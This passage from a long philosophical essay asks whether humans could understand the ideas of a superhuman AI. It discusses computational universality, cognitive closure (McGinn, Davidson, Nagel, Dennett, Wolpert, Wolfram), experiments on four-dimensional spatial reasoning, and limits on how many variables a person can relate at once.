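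Sharing the work among more people would speed up the calculation without making it any more intelligible to them. If eight billion people each did one operation a second and passed on their results instantly, they would need 25 seconds per fragment and about two hours for the whole answer. Even if the answer were an important new idea, nobody would have known what any of the sums were about while doing them. They would have to read the answer to learn the idea.

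### When does a difference of degree become one of kind?

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that philosophers stop too soon when they ask only whether something is computable. Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. Aaronson writes that the gaps it deals with are often so vast that we have to consider them qualitative as well as quantitative. His example is the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book, which is a finite task that nobody could complete.

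Aaronson applies this to knowledge. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2 to the power 43,112,609, minus 1. The description "the first prime larger than that" picks out exactly one number, and a program that tried the candidates in order would eventually find it. Yet we wouldn't say that we know this prime. Aaronson suggests that the difference is speed. We have a fast method for writing out the digits of the record holder, but no method that we can prove is comparably fast for the next prime. On this account, knowing something usually means being able to produce the answer in a reasonable time.

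A person with a pencil and a copy of a superhuman mind's program is in a similar position. She has a procedure that will eventually produce the mind's ideas, but it would be odd to say that she already has those ideas, or even that they are within her reach.

Aaronson draws his dividing line between polynomial growth, where the work increases like n or n², and exponential growth, where it increases like 2ⁿ. Simulation by hand falls on the polynomial side, so his distinction doesn't establish a difference in kind. If a computer produces fifty fragments a second, it is about ten trillion times faster than the clerk, but a longer answer increases the time for both in about the same proportion. A complexity theorist would ignore a fixed factor like that, which is why Aaronson, in his blog post, could treat faster minds as history in slow motion. But the factor matters to the clerk, who would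 need nearly eighty lifetimes of eighty years each to produce one fragment.

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly says that all thinking is equivalent if we ignore time and memory, but that no real thinker can ignore them. He goes on to claim that only something very like human tissue could have very humanlike thoughts. That doesn't follow, since computers made of quite different materials could run the same program at similar speeds.

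Exponential gaps do appear when people have to *find* an idea. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but most people would get stuck trying to find the prime factors of 1,591, and even the best computers get stuck on much longer numbers. The same could be true of minds. Aaronson mentions the mathematician Gil Kalai's suggestion that an efficient program able to converse like a human might exist, but that finding it would take exponentially large resources.

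Complexity also supplies an answer to Searle. In *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, Šekrst and Skansi (2021) complain that he and some of his best-known critics ignored complexity. A program could hold a conversation without understanding it by looking up each reply in a table of every possible conversation, but the table would not fit in the observable universe. A program that conversed just as well and did fit would need a way to produce its replies without storing them all. Aaronson reports the argument that it would have to contain representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning, though he is reluctant to conclude that it would therefore be conscious. Šekrst and Skansi give the small-scale example of a child who multiplies 771 by 81. She knows 7 × 8 by heart but has to work out the rest by a method, which she would not need if she had memorised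 every product.

This helps Deutsch's argument, because if a superhuman program is far smaller than the table of its answers, it must exploit some structure in its subject, and people might be able to learn that structure without doing the 200 billion sums.

### Pencils, notation and brain add-ons

Deutsch would also object that nobody has to simulate a machine by hand, because we can run the program on a computer and study what it does. Aaronson asks in a footnote why pencil and paper should be legitimate when a computer is not, and it is hard to think of a good reason. If a computer is allowed, the simulation no longer takes 6,300 years, and the remaining question is whether the user can make sense of the results.

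People can often understand a result without carrying out the computation, because the explanation is much shorter. They understand why sorting brings duplicate records together without following twenty million steps. Another commenter in the thread observes that he could in principle compute an enormous value of the extremely fast-growing Ackermann function without understanding the result, while he understands other things that he has never computed. But some results may have no short explanation. In those cases, the machine will have carried out the computation, but it won't have a short explanation either.

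Memory is a harder case. A critic in the thread points out that only a machine with unlimited memory is truly universal, and human brains are finite. A defender of Deutsch answers that we can make more memory whenever we need it. That is true of storage, but a library doesn't increase the handful of items a person can hold in mind at once. Good notation helps with this, as words like "aunt" do, and mathematicians have extended their reach this way many times. We don't know whether every idea can be packed into pieces we can manage.

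Another kind of mind might have special hardware for a concept that humans lack. Deutsch told Patel that this hardware could only be a computer of some sort that exchanges signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device could send the same signals, so a person born without the circuits for love or mathematical insight could have them fitted. Such enhancement could also supply the talents that Bostrom thought no human has.

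It is a good reply to anyone who thinks the limit is permanent, but it changes what "humans can understand" means. Deutsch also thinks intricate changes to apes' neurons could give them a fully human intellect. By that standard, quantum theory isn't beyond apes, and hardly anything is beyond anyone. The commenter who remembered kindergarten accepts that a gradually enhanced version of himself might come to understand anything, but he doubts that this future self could come back and explain it to him as he is now.

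### Finding, following and grasping

Universality is almost no evidence that people could *find* a machine's ideas, because the clerk is given the program. On Deutsch's theory, an explanation is within human reach, but the theory doesn't predict when anyone will think of it, so it is compatible with a machine staying far ahead of us indefinitely. It has even less bearing on machines that are not explainers. A follower of Deutsch argues in *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* that language models only remix what exists. Even if that were right, a system can find a winning move or a useful design without being a person in Deutsch's sense.

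The argument from computation works better for following an idea's steps, where tools can supply speed and storage, than for grasping the idea as a whole. A mathematician can have a computer check a billion-line proof and believe the result, but she still hasn't taken in the whole proof. She won't unless somebody finds a shorter version or a better notation, or changes her brain.

Universality rules out one reason people might be unable to *grasp* an idea, which is that the machine performs some elementary operation we cannot. This is a weak guarantee, because Bostrom's twenty poodles would have it too and be no closer to understanding a mortgage. To conclude that no concept is closed to us, one must also accept Deutsch's claim that explanation has a threshold and that humans have crossed it. That claim may be true, but it does not follow from the theory of computation.

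## Could some concepts be closed to the human mind, and would we know?

Deutsch asks anyone who thinks human understanding has a limit to explain why the limit exists. Some philosophers have tried to explain this by arguing that every mind forms its concepts in a particular way, and that ours may be unable to form the concepts needed to understand parts of the world.

### How a mind's structure could limit it

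The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a general version of this argument in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. Any mind must have some built-in structure, and that structure affects which concepts it can acquire. So there will be thoughts it isn't equipped to think. We readily accept this about spiders, and it would be odd if humans were the one exception.

Fodor's argument is weakest where it infers that the mind has limits from the fact that it has a structure. A universal computer has a definite structure, yet it can run any program that fits in its memory. If acquiring a concept is like loading a program, one fixed structure might be enough for all concepts. The argument holds only if humans form concepts in a more specialised way than that.

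The linguist Noam Chomsky gave a reason to think that some concepts are closed to the human mind. A child learns her first language from a few years of patchy examples, which would be hopeless if she had to consider every conceivable grammar. Chomsky argued that children are born expecting grammars of a certain kind, and that these expectations would hinder them if they met a language built on other principles. More generally, the abilities that make us good at some tasks may make us bad at others. Chomsky therefore divided unanswered questions into "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve, and "mysteries", which they are not. But people can sometimes work around the limits of a specialised ability. For example, many adults learn a programming language from a book, although no toddler could pick one up by overhearing it.

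In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn built on both and gave cognitive closure its usual definition. A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its "concept-forming procedures" do not allow it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys' minds are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real, just as ultraviolet light is real although we can't see it.

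McGinn's most useful example is an imaginary creature that can only form ideas by copying what it perceives. He calls this a Humean mind, because David Hume thought that human minds work this way. If the creature heated a sealed container of gas and noticed that the pressure rose with the temperature, it might well wonder why. The explanation is that the gas consists of molecules, which hit the walls harder as the gas gets hotter. But nobody can perceive a molecule, so the creature could understand the question and never understand the answer. It would probably conclude that gases were deeply mysterious, even though the difficulty came from its own way of forming ideas.

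The philosopher John Locke thought people were in roughly this position. He believed our senses limit our ideas of matter so tightly that a true science of matter would always be beyond us. As McGinn admits, Locke now seems to have been wrong, since humans turned out to be able to form ideas of things they cannot perceive.

### Consciousness as a candidate

McGinn argued that people really are closed to one explanation, that of how the brain produces conscious experience. His argument goes roughly like this:

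1. Some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, because the alternative is a miracle.
2. Looking inward doesn't reveal the property. We are aware of our experiences, but not of how they depend on the brain.
3. Looking at the brain doesn't reveal it either. Our senses show us things arranged in space, and no arrangement in space seems able to explain why there is any experience at all.
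4. We can't infer the property from what we see in the brain, because physical observations only ever call for more physical concepts. We get the idea of a molecule, for example, by imagining something like a visible object but much smaller.
5. We have no other way to form the concept, so we are closed to it.

The fourth step is the easiest to resist, because it covers only what scientists could infer from observing the brain, and scientists also ask people what they are experiencing. A theory that had to account for both kinds of data might need a concept that neither would suggest alone. The third step relies on our failure to imagine a satisfying answer, and people have often failed to imagine answers that were later found. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that the closure thesis is an intuition rather than an argument and doesn't fit the history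 of ideas.

McGinn also used the example of bats, which find their way by echoes. Thomas Nagel had argued that we cannot conceive of what this is like for them. McGinn reasoned that a full theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces a bat's experiences, and that nobody could understand such a theory without knowing what those experiences are like. He concluded that at least part of the theory is closed to us. One could reply that a theory might explain which brains produce which experiences without giving its readers those experiences, just as someone born blind can learn a great deal about how colour vision works.

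If McGinn was right about consciousness, a more intelligent machine would not necessarily understand it better than we do. He held that the obstacle is the type of problem, not its complexity, and that the missing theory is probably simpler than many we already understand. Our descendants would still be stuck, however large their frontal lobes, if they got their concepts of the brain and of consciousness from perception and introspection. A mind that could solve the problem might have to think about brains without relying on either, the way we think about numbers. McGinn left open whether such a mind is possible, so his best example of a closed concept may be closed to every mind, including artificial ones.

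### Using a theory that makes no intuitive sense

Most people who have studied quantum mechanics know the feeling of doing the calculations without being able to imagine what they describe. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confused two conditions that this experience shows to be different. People are *psychologically* closed to a theory if they can never grasp it intuitively, and *representationally* closed to some part of the world if they can never produce a true theory of it.

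People can intuitively grasp a false theory, and they can also find a true one without grasping it intuitively. Astronomers once had an excellent intuitive grasp of Ptolemy's system, in which the sun goes round the earth, but the system was false. Perhaps nobody can really imagine a particle being in two places at once, but physicists can write down the equations and correctly predict what particles will do. Mathematicians handle infinity in equations while struggling to imagine endless space. So even if the true theory of consciousness would always leave us baffled, scientists might still find it, test it and use it. Vlerick and Boudry think that McGinn's evidence consists almost entirely of bafflement, so it doesn't show whether we could find such a theory.

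This objection seems right about the premise that no visible property of the brain would ever satisfy us. It is less fair to the fourth step of McGinn's argument, which concerns how people acquire concepts, not how they feel about them. If that step were sound, nobody could produce the theory in the first place. Vlerick and Boudry add that they have shown only that McGinn's argument fails, not that the human mind is open to everything.

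Their distinction also makes the "cannot grasp" sense of the question more precise. For Vlerick and Boudry, grasping a theory requires a coherent web of representations that fits the relevant facts. Copying out the theory's symbols is not enough, or the clerk who did sums for a language model would understand everything the model wrote. A physicist has such a web for quantum mechanics. She can say what would happen if someone closed one slit in a double-slit experiment, and she would notice if a colleague applied the theory wrongly. It would be strange to say that quantum mechanics is beyond her just because it never feels natural. If people could use a machine's theory this competently, it would be within human reach even if no one ever found it intuitive.

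### Could we recognise a concept that we couldn't translate?

The philosopher Donald Davidson (1973) also challenged the idea of alien concepts in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. He was arguing against conceptual relativism, the view that different peoples or periods organise experience by different schemes and that what is true depends on the scheme. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes* explains, he identified a scheme with a set of languages that people can translate into one another. Two really different schemes would then need two languages with no translation between them. But our main evidence that some noises or marks are a language is that we can work out what some of them mean. If we could translate nothing, we would have little reason to think anyone was speaking, and if we could translate a good deal, we would have found that the speakers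 mostly share our concepts. Either way, nobody could be in a position to judge that someone else's concepts were radically different from their own.

All of this could be true and some concepts could still be beyond us. Davidson argued against the idea of a rival scheme with its own truths, but a mind that surpassed ours might have all our concepts and some extra ones. Translation could then work in only one direction, just as a physicist can express everything a six-year-old says about magnets but not vice versa. An artificial mind that had learned from human writing would be in much the same position as the physicist, since people could understand much of what it wrote.

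We can also have evidence that a term means something without being able to translate it. Suppose a machine designs medicines, and its notes keep using a term that nobody can define. The medicines work, but the designs get worse when researchers delete the term from the notes. The researchers would have good reason to believe that the term meant something, even though they couldn't say what.

Nagel objected to the step from "we could never recognise it" to "it makes no sense to suppose that it exists". In his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*, he called this a form of idealism because it makes what exists depend on what we can think. According to the essay *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, Nagel was rejecting the thesis that, necessarily, if something exists, there could be someone who counts as one of us and conceives that it exists. Counting as one of us means having mental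 capacities not very different from Nagel's.

Nagel's counterexample starts from people who never develop past the mental age of nine. They have language and know many things, but they will never understand the general theory of relativity. Suppose everyone were like this. One of them might suggest that the world has features none of them could ever understand. Another might reply, as Davidson would, that the suggestion is empty because nobody can say what these features are. We can see that the first speaker would be right. If there could be beings as far beyond us as we are beyond the nine-year-olds, we may be in the same position. Nagel thought it makes no difference whether such beings actually exist, since relativity would be just as true in a world where nobody could understand it.

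The comparison shows that the idea of a closed concept makes sense, but not that any concepts are closed to us. We know what the nine-year-olds are missing only because we have the concepts they lack, and nobody is available to tell us what we might be missing. Deutsch would add that there may be a threshold between them and us but none above us.

### What grammar can and cannot do

Daniel Dennett thought that language makes the comparison with monkeys misleading. A monkey can't even ask what an electron is, so it is never puzzled by one. People can ask about anything they can put into words, and grammar lets them form endlessly many sentences. In his 1995 book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett used this to argue against Fodor and Chomsky. He asked why, if people can in principle understand every sentence of English, they couldn't understand whichever sentences best state the solution to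 the problem of consciousness.

This argument assumes that the solution can be stated in sentences, and that anyone who knows the grammar can understand them. The second assumption is doubtful. Grammar lets us understand unlimited combinations of words, but only if we already understand the words. A nine-year-old can see that "every compact metric space is complete" is a well-formed sentence and have no idea what it means. Someone could explain "compact" and "metric" to her, but the explanations will contain other words that need explaining, and eventually she must either have the concepts already or acquire them in some other way. Combining familiar words does sometimes get us to a new concept, as when we describe a molecule as being like a grain of sand but far too small to see. But no combination of words seems to give a person blind from birth the experience of red.

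Being able to ask a question also doesn't guarantee being able to understand the answer. McGinn's creature could ask about its gas, and children ask about things like death and money years before they can follow a proper explanation. Dennett's point does show that animals are poor evidence for this kind of closure, in which a mind can ask a question but never understand the answer, though if anything in nature has that problem, humans probably do.

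### Are language and mathematics themselves narrow?

Dennett saw the endless supply of sentences in human language as a sign of its power, but the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert is struck by how little those sentences include. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, observes that every proof in mathematics is a finite sequence of statements, and that every statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. Ordinary speech has the same form. So either the deepest facts about the world happen to fit a tool that people developed for everyday conversation, or we notice only the facts that fit it. In the second case, the world would seem to suit our language however much of it we were missing.

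One of Wolpert's two arguments from biology for expecting us to be limited is that brains use a great deal of energy, so evolution should have given us little more intelligence than our ancestors needed to survive on the savanna. He writes that in evolutionary terms it may be that "it is stupid to be smart". If full knowledge of reality requires an ability that was no use on the savanna and isn't a by-product of a useful one, then we lack it. But the argument doesn't show that there is any such ability, and people developed quantum physics even though it was no use on the savanna either. Wolpert suggests that tools and culture built on each other to make this possible, but he doubts that they have given us any wholly new *kind* of ability.

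Wolpert's other argument is statistical. Billions of species have lived on earth, and every one that we can assess was unable to understand some feature of reality. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if something has happened n times out of n, the probability that it will happen next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). With a billion species, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion. Wolpert rightly calls this argument crude, since the same rule would imply that humans almost certainly can't write because no other species can.

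The point about finite strings is more interesting, but it does little to distinguish people from machines. A program is also a finite string, and at every step a digital computer holds a finite string of 0s and 1s. If some truths need infinitely long sentences, an artificial mind on an ordinary computer will have as much trouble with them as we do. Mathematicians have studied logics with infinitely long sentences, but Wolpert replies that they do so in papers of finite length, and so only refer to infinite structures without grasping them. The numeral 7 also only refers to a number, though. If a theory that fits the facts is enough for understanding, as Vlerick and Boudry maintain, then referring to infinite structures may be enough to understand them.

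Wolpert's best example, which doesn't depend on strings, is the paramecium. This single-celled organism cannot answer questions about physics, or even have the idea of a question. Yet we can hardly imagine understanding anything without asking questions. Wolpert wonders whether we lack something equally basic. He means things we could not conceive of at all, rather than facts we can describe but never find out, such as how many cells a particular dinosaur had, or Gödel's unprovable statements, which mathematicians can also describe. He concludes that we can never definitely rule out such inconceivable things and, in practice, can never confirm them.

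### What a larger brain might add

Stephen Wolfram, who created the Wolfram programming language, has a more modest idea of what we might be missing, based on what he calls computational irreducibility. If today is a Monday, we can work out what day it will be in a thousand days without counting through them. The days repeat every seven, and a thousand days is 142 weeks and six days, so it will be a Sunday. Wolfram holds that many systems, including some with very simple rules, allow no such shortcut. The only general way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step.

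According to Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), such systems always contain some regularities that do allow shortcuts, and he calls these "pockets of reducibility". Concepts are how brains take advantage of them. The word "rock" lets us predict roughly what will happen when we drop one without calculating the path of every atom. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, while the patterns inside a present-day neural network can include millions of what he calls "emergent concepts", most of which have no name in any language. (He adds that many of them may be of no use outside the place in the network where they occur.)

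A bigger brain of the same general kind as ours could hold more concepts and more working memory. It might use a single word where we need a phrase, or understand much more deeply nested sentences. It could control machines with too many moving parts for us, as digital controllers already do with four-rotor drones. It might also know enough about enough subjects to see analogies that no human specialist would notice. And it could build higher "towers of abstraction", in which each concept depends on the ones below. Mathematicians, for example, went from numbers to functions, then to spaces whose points are functions.

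Most of these advantages are about how much a mind can find and follow. Wolfram finds that higher abstractions rarely feel different in structure once he has understood them. Some seemed to need a bigger brain until somebody explained them well. The idea of a universal computer, for example, arrived very late in history but is now quite easy to teach. But combinators, which express all of computation with a few abstract operations, are more than a century old and still almost impenetrable to most people. Wolfram suspects that they are in some sense beyond anything that works like a brain, whatever its size.

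Irreducibility therefore limits larger minds as well as smaller ones. A mind with a million times our capacity would find more shortcuts than we do, but where no shortcut exists, it would still have to run every step. Wolfram expects that it could at least give us a rough version of its ideas, as we might for a five-year-old. He also compares us to a dog that overhears a conversation about philosophy and catches an occasional "sit" or "fetch". Which comparison is closer matters a great deal, because five-year-olds grow up to understand the full version. His essay gives no way to decide between them, and most of it is informed speculation rather than experimental work on large minds.

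### Why nobody can produce an example

If no human could grasp a thought, no human could understand an example of it. People may therefore be unable to tell whether a supposed example is closed to them, merely difficult and badly explained, or nonsense. They can at most describe such a thought without grasping it, as McGinn did with "the property that explains consciousness". People can use that phrase correctly without knowing what the property is, or even whether it exists.

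This makes the historical record hard to interpret. People have come to understand many strange ideas, but that is weak evidence that nothing is closed to us. Every idea in our textbooks is there because somebody understood it, and this would be true even if half of reality were beyond us. For the same reason, we can't conclude much from Wolfram's finding that abstractions seem familiar once he has understood them. Long failure to understand something is also weak evidence that it is closed to us. Locke could have cited two thousand years of failure to explain what matter is, but chemists began to make real progress within about a century of his death.

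Any evidence that a concept is closed to us would have to be indirect, because we could not check by understanding the concept ourselves. Wolpert suggests asking our successors, whether artificial minds or altered humans, since they might see our limits as we see those of a nine-year-old. We could test their answer by checking whether they used the concept to do things we can't, and whether people who studied it for years ever learned to use it on a new problem. If nobody learned to, the concept might be closed to us, or our successors might have taught it badly.

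## How well can people picture and reason beyond three dimensions?

Nobody can give an example of a thought that humans cannot grasp, but researchers can test a milder limit using four-dimensional space, which most people say they can't picture. Its geometry follows exact rules, so an experimenter can ask someone about a four-dimensional object and check the answer by calculation.

### Slices, shadows and analogies

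Mathematicians who work with higher dimensions usually describe a set of tricks rather than a single mental picture. One trick is to take slices. If a ball passed through a flat world, its inhabitants would see a dot grow into a disc and shrink again. If a four-dimensional ball passed through our space, we would see a point grow into an ordinary ball and then shrink to nothing. If the four-dimensional ball has a radius of 5, a slice 3 units from its centre is an ordinary ball of radius √(5² − 3²) = 4.

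Another trick is projection, which means studying an object's shadow. A wire cube with a lamp just above it casts a shadow that looks like a small square inside a larger one, with lines joining their corners. A hypercube, the four-dimensional version of a cube, can cast a three-dimensional shadow that looks like a small cube inside a larger one, again with the corners joined.

People can work out how many edges a hypercube has by analogy with a cube. A cube is two squares with matching corners joined, so it has 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 edges. A hypercube is two cubes with matching corners joined, so it has 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 edges.

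Some people also use colour or temperature for the fourth direction. For a knotted loop of string, "hot" and "cold" can stand for positions along the fourth dimension. Two pieces of string collide only if they are in the same place at the same temperature, so you can warm one strand where it crosses another, move it through and cool it again. Enough of these moves will untie any knotted loop in four dimensions.

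William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for his work on the geometry of surfaces and three-dimensional spaces, was famous for his ability to visualise. He was born with a squint and had trouble seeing depth as a small child. According to an obituary by the mathematicians David Gabai and Steven Kerckhoff, he decided in his first year at school to practise visualisation every day. When people asked how he saw in four or five dimensions, he said it was the same as in three, because you reconstruct things from two-dimensional projections. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he wrote that people think better about a shape when they imagine it as big enough to walk around in than when they imagine it in their hands.

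Others claim much less ability to picture higher dimensions. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton joked that the way to deal with fourteen dimensions is to picture three and say "fourteen" to yourself very loudly.

### A four-dimensional maze

These accounts don't show whether a mathematician sees four dimensions or is just very good at working them out. In *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans*, Aflalo and Graziano (2008) looked for an objective measure. Five adults played a computer game at home, typically for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks.

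Each maze was a corridor with four straight stretches and three right-angle bends. In the four-dimensional mazes, one bend went left or right, one went up or down, and one went "hot" or "cold", which were arbitrary names for the two directions along the fourth dimension. Red and blue tints helped the player tell these two directions apart. To a beginner, a bend towards hot looked like a dead end. At the far end, the player had to turn and point straight back at the hidden starting place. The program then showed the error in degrees, which would average 90 for someone who pointed at random.

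A player with only three-dimensional skill could do much better than that by ignoring one of the four stretches. Aflalo and Graziano simulated a player with a perfect three-dimensional sense of direction who always ignored the first stretch, and it missed by 28 degrees on average. Four of the five people beat this benchmark, averaging 15.7, 15.6, 7.6 and 16.8 degrees in their last ten runs. The fifth averaged 28.1 and gave up. The successful players improved quickly at first, then levelled off, then improved again. The quickest had reached the final level by about the thirtieth run.

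Aflalo and Graziano argued that no simple trick could explain this. Whenever a player turned a corner, a stretch that had been behind might now be to the left or above, so the player had to track how all four dimensions mixed. In a review of this research, *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces*, Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh (2020) report the psychologist Ranxiao Frances Wang's objection that a player can solve the task algebraically without forming any four-dimensional representation.

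A simple rule works quite well. If you walk north, then turn left and walk west, your starting point is behind you and to your left, the side you turned towards. Similarly, if your only turns in a maze are left, then up, then hot, the start is behind you, to the left, up and hot. Each four-dimensional maze had exactly one bend of each kind, so no later turn breaks the rule. A player who weighted all four directions equally and ignored the lengths would miss by only about 12 to 15 degrees on average, depending on how one counts the corner cubes.

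Three of the four successful players did no better than that. Nobody knows whether they used this rule, but beating 28 degrees doesn't rule it out. The best player's 7.6 degrees is harder to explain unless the player paid some attention to the lengths, though they could have done that with arithmetic too.

### Judging distances, volumes and shapes

Feedback makes it easier to discover a rule by trial and error, so other researchers withheld it. Ogmen and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which Michael Ambinder, Wang and others showed four adults a four-dimensional relative of the tetrahedron in virtual reality. The observers saw one three-dimensional slice after another, as if walking along the fourth dimension. They then judged the distance between two corners or the angle of a surface, without being told how they had done. Their answers rose with the true values, which accounted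 for between 29% and 81% of the variation, depending on the person and the task. The experimenters thought that the observers were using visual imagery rather than algebra, but described it as primitive and short-lived.

These judgements may not need a four-dimensional picture either. Suppose two corners are 3 units apart in the space the observer can see and 4 units apart along the fourth dimension. By Pythagoras, the true distance is 5. The observer could note the visible gap and how long the second corner took to appear, and give a bigger answer when either was bigger. She would often get the exact distance wrong, but her answers would still correlate with the true distances.

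Wang recognised the problem that a distance is a one-dimensional property and an angle is a two-dimensional one, even in a four-dimensional object. In a study published in 2014, she therefore asked three adults to judge hypervolume, the four-dimensional counterpart of volume. (A hypercube with sides of length 2 has a hypervolume of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16.) The observers watched the objects rotate and again got no feedback. Their judgements correlated with the true hypervolumes, with coefficients between 0.44 and 0.73. Hypervolume is a better choice of property, but objects with a large hypervolume also tend to look large in their three-dimensional views, so someone who judged by general size would do better than chance. Wang and a critic, Andrew Frank, later argued in print about whether the task requires a four-dimensional representation.

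Part of that argument is about how strict the standard should be. In *What counts as the evidence for three-dimensional and four-dimensional spatial representations?*, Wang and Street (2013) say that doing better than chance on new shortcut or spatial reasoning problems is enough to show a representation, even if the answers are inaccurate or biased, or the person handles each dimension separately. By this standard, people clearly can represent four dimensions. But such a representation might be only a rough set of separate estimates, which is much less than seeing a hypercube as we see a box.

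In a 2018 experiment by Takanobu Miwa and colleagues, which Ogmen and colleagues also describe, twelve people spent up to three hours exploring a hypercube by changing their viewpoint on its three-dimensional projection. Eight of them could then find their way to at least 70% of a set of checkpoints. In a second test, they saw several views of a hypercube with differently coloured sides and had to answer questions such as which colour was opposite green. Seven did well. Such a question can be answered by elimination as well as by mental rotation. Each side of a hypercube, like each side of a cube, touches every other side except the one opposite, so crossing off every colour that touches green leaves the answer.

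*Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces* (He, Nguyen, Ogmen and colleagues, 2023) used a task closer to ordinary seeing. When a coffee cup turns, its image on the retina changes shape, but we see a rigid cup. Similarly, when a rigid hypercube rotates in four dimensions, its three-dimensional projection stretches and squashes. Observers in a virtual reality headset had three seconds to say which of two moving objects was rigid and which was really changing shape. Six students took part, including one of the authors, and the researchers excluded one who scored close to chance. The other five got between 65% and 83% right from a fixed viewpoint, and between 90% and 100% in a second experiment where they could move their heads.

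Those scores combine hypercubes with ordinary cubes, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. But five people are too few to show that there is no difference, and response times did differ in the second experiment. The observers might also have learned to spot the distortion that marked the non-rigid objects. He and colleagues argue against this, noting that irregular shapes were no harder than regular ones. They still call the result "3 1/2 D perception", because they found no evidence that anyone fully experienced a four-dimensional object.

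A pilot study in a master's thesis from Aalto University, *The perception and learning of 4D object geometry in humans*, suggests that some of this learning is narrow. People looked at flat images of four-dimensional objects and judged whether two of them showed the same shape or mirror-image shapes. With a new shape each time and no feedback, they did little better than chance. They did better with feedback, and with one familiar shape they got nearly everything right even without it. If they had learned a general sense of four-dimensional shape, we would expect them to do better on new objects.

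A line drawing of a cube seems to flip between two orientations if you stare at it. *A Live Experience of Four-Dimensional Structure*, a paper in the journal *Perception*, describes the same effect with a drawing of a hypercube, which can flip between as many as 28 three-dimensional interpretations, each a correct local view of the hypercube. This suggests that people see the hypercube as a series of three-dimensional views, which they have to put together some other way.

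But a person can be very good at something without this kind of seeing. Ogmen and colleagues recall old experiments in which people wore goggles that turned the world upside down. With practice, the wearers could ride a bicycle through city streets, but the world generally still looked upside down to them. Someone might likewise learn to get around in four dimensions without picturing them or being able to state the rules she was following.

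### Geometry without sight

Blind mathematicians are the clearest evidence that geometry doesn't depend on seeing. Bernard Morin, blind from the age of six, worked out one of the first explicit ways to turn a sphere inside out by letting the surface pass through itself without tearing or creasing. Most people find this hard to follow even with an animation. Morin made clay models of the stages so that sighted colleagues could understand them.

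Lev Pontryagin lost his sight in an accident at fourteen and became a leading topologist of the twentieth century. Topologists study the properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending. Mathematicians still use his "Pontryagin classes" to tell apart certain spaces with four or more dimensions.

Both men could see as children, so they may have kept some visual imagery. Nicholas Saunderson is less likely to have done so, because smallpox blinded him at about the age of one. He later held Isaac Newton's old chair at Cambridge, where he lectured on optics. His geometry was three-dimensional, but he can hardly have learned it from visual memories.

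In her 2002 article *The World of Blind Mathematicians*, Allyn Jackson discusses the idea that blindness might help in some ways. The image on a retina is flat, so a sighted person has to infer depth from it, while a hand can feel all the way round an object. Whether or not that is right, being unable to picture four dimensions is a weaker limit than it first appears. Pontryagin was blind and couldn't see any of the objects he studied, however many dimensions they had.

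### How many things can a person relate at once?

Anyone who reasons about the maze without a picture has to combine four lengths in her head. This runs into a different limit, the number of quantities, spatial or not, that a person can consider together.

Suppose a gardener finds that a fertiliser increases her tomato crop more in the sun than in the shade. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one variable depends on another. If the fertiliser's extra benefit in the sun is larger on clay than on sand, there is a three-way interaction between fertiliser, light and soil. Most people can understand this after a moment's thought.

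Then she tries two watering schedules. The table shows how many kilograms the fertiliser adds in each case.

| Watering and soil | Sun | Shade |
|---|---|---|
| Daily, clay | 6 | 2 |
| Daily, sand | 3 | 2 |
| Weekly, clay | 5 | 4 |
| Weekly, sand | 6 | 1 |

With daily watering, sun increases the benefit of the fertiliser by 4 kilograms on clay and 1 on sand, so the increase is 3 kilograms larger on clay. With weekly watering, sun increases the benefit by 1 kilogram on clay and 5 on sand, so the increase is 4 kilograms smaller on clay. Sun therefore increases the benefit of fertiliser, and it does so more on clay than on sand if the gardener waters daily, but less on clay than on sand if she waters weekly. This is a four-way interaction. The arithmetic is only subtraction, but many readers will lose track of the sentence describing the interaction before they reach its end. We could make the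 interaction five-way by adding two varieties of tomato and asking how the whole pattern differs between them.

In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to complete descriptions of graphs showing interactions like these. The researchers chose interactions because they are hard to break into parts that can be dealt with separately. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on a five-way interaction people did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables are about the most that a person can relate at once.

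The psychologist Nelson Cowan found a similar limit in short-term memory. In a 2001 review, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, he looked at experiments that made it hard for people to repeat items to themselves or group them together, and concluded that adults usually hold about four. George Miller's older estimate of seven came largely from tasks in which people could use these strategies. Nobody knows for certain that the two limits have the same cause, since storing four items is different from relating them.

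Neither limit applies to everything the brain does. Faces differ in far more than four ways, yet we recognise them at a glance, without being able to say how the distance between the eyes combines with the shape of the jaw. The limit of four applies to things a person deliberately holds in mind and compares.

### Chunking

People get round these limits by chunking, or treating several items as one. Most people can't remember the digits 1 0 6 6 1 9 4 5 2 0 0 1 after one hearing, but they can easily remember them as the years 1066, 1945 and 2001. Cowan estimates that people can hold four chunks in mind at once, however much each chunk contains.

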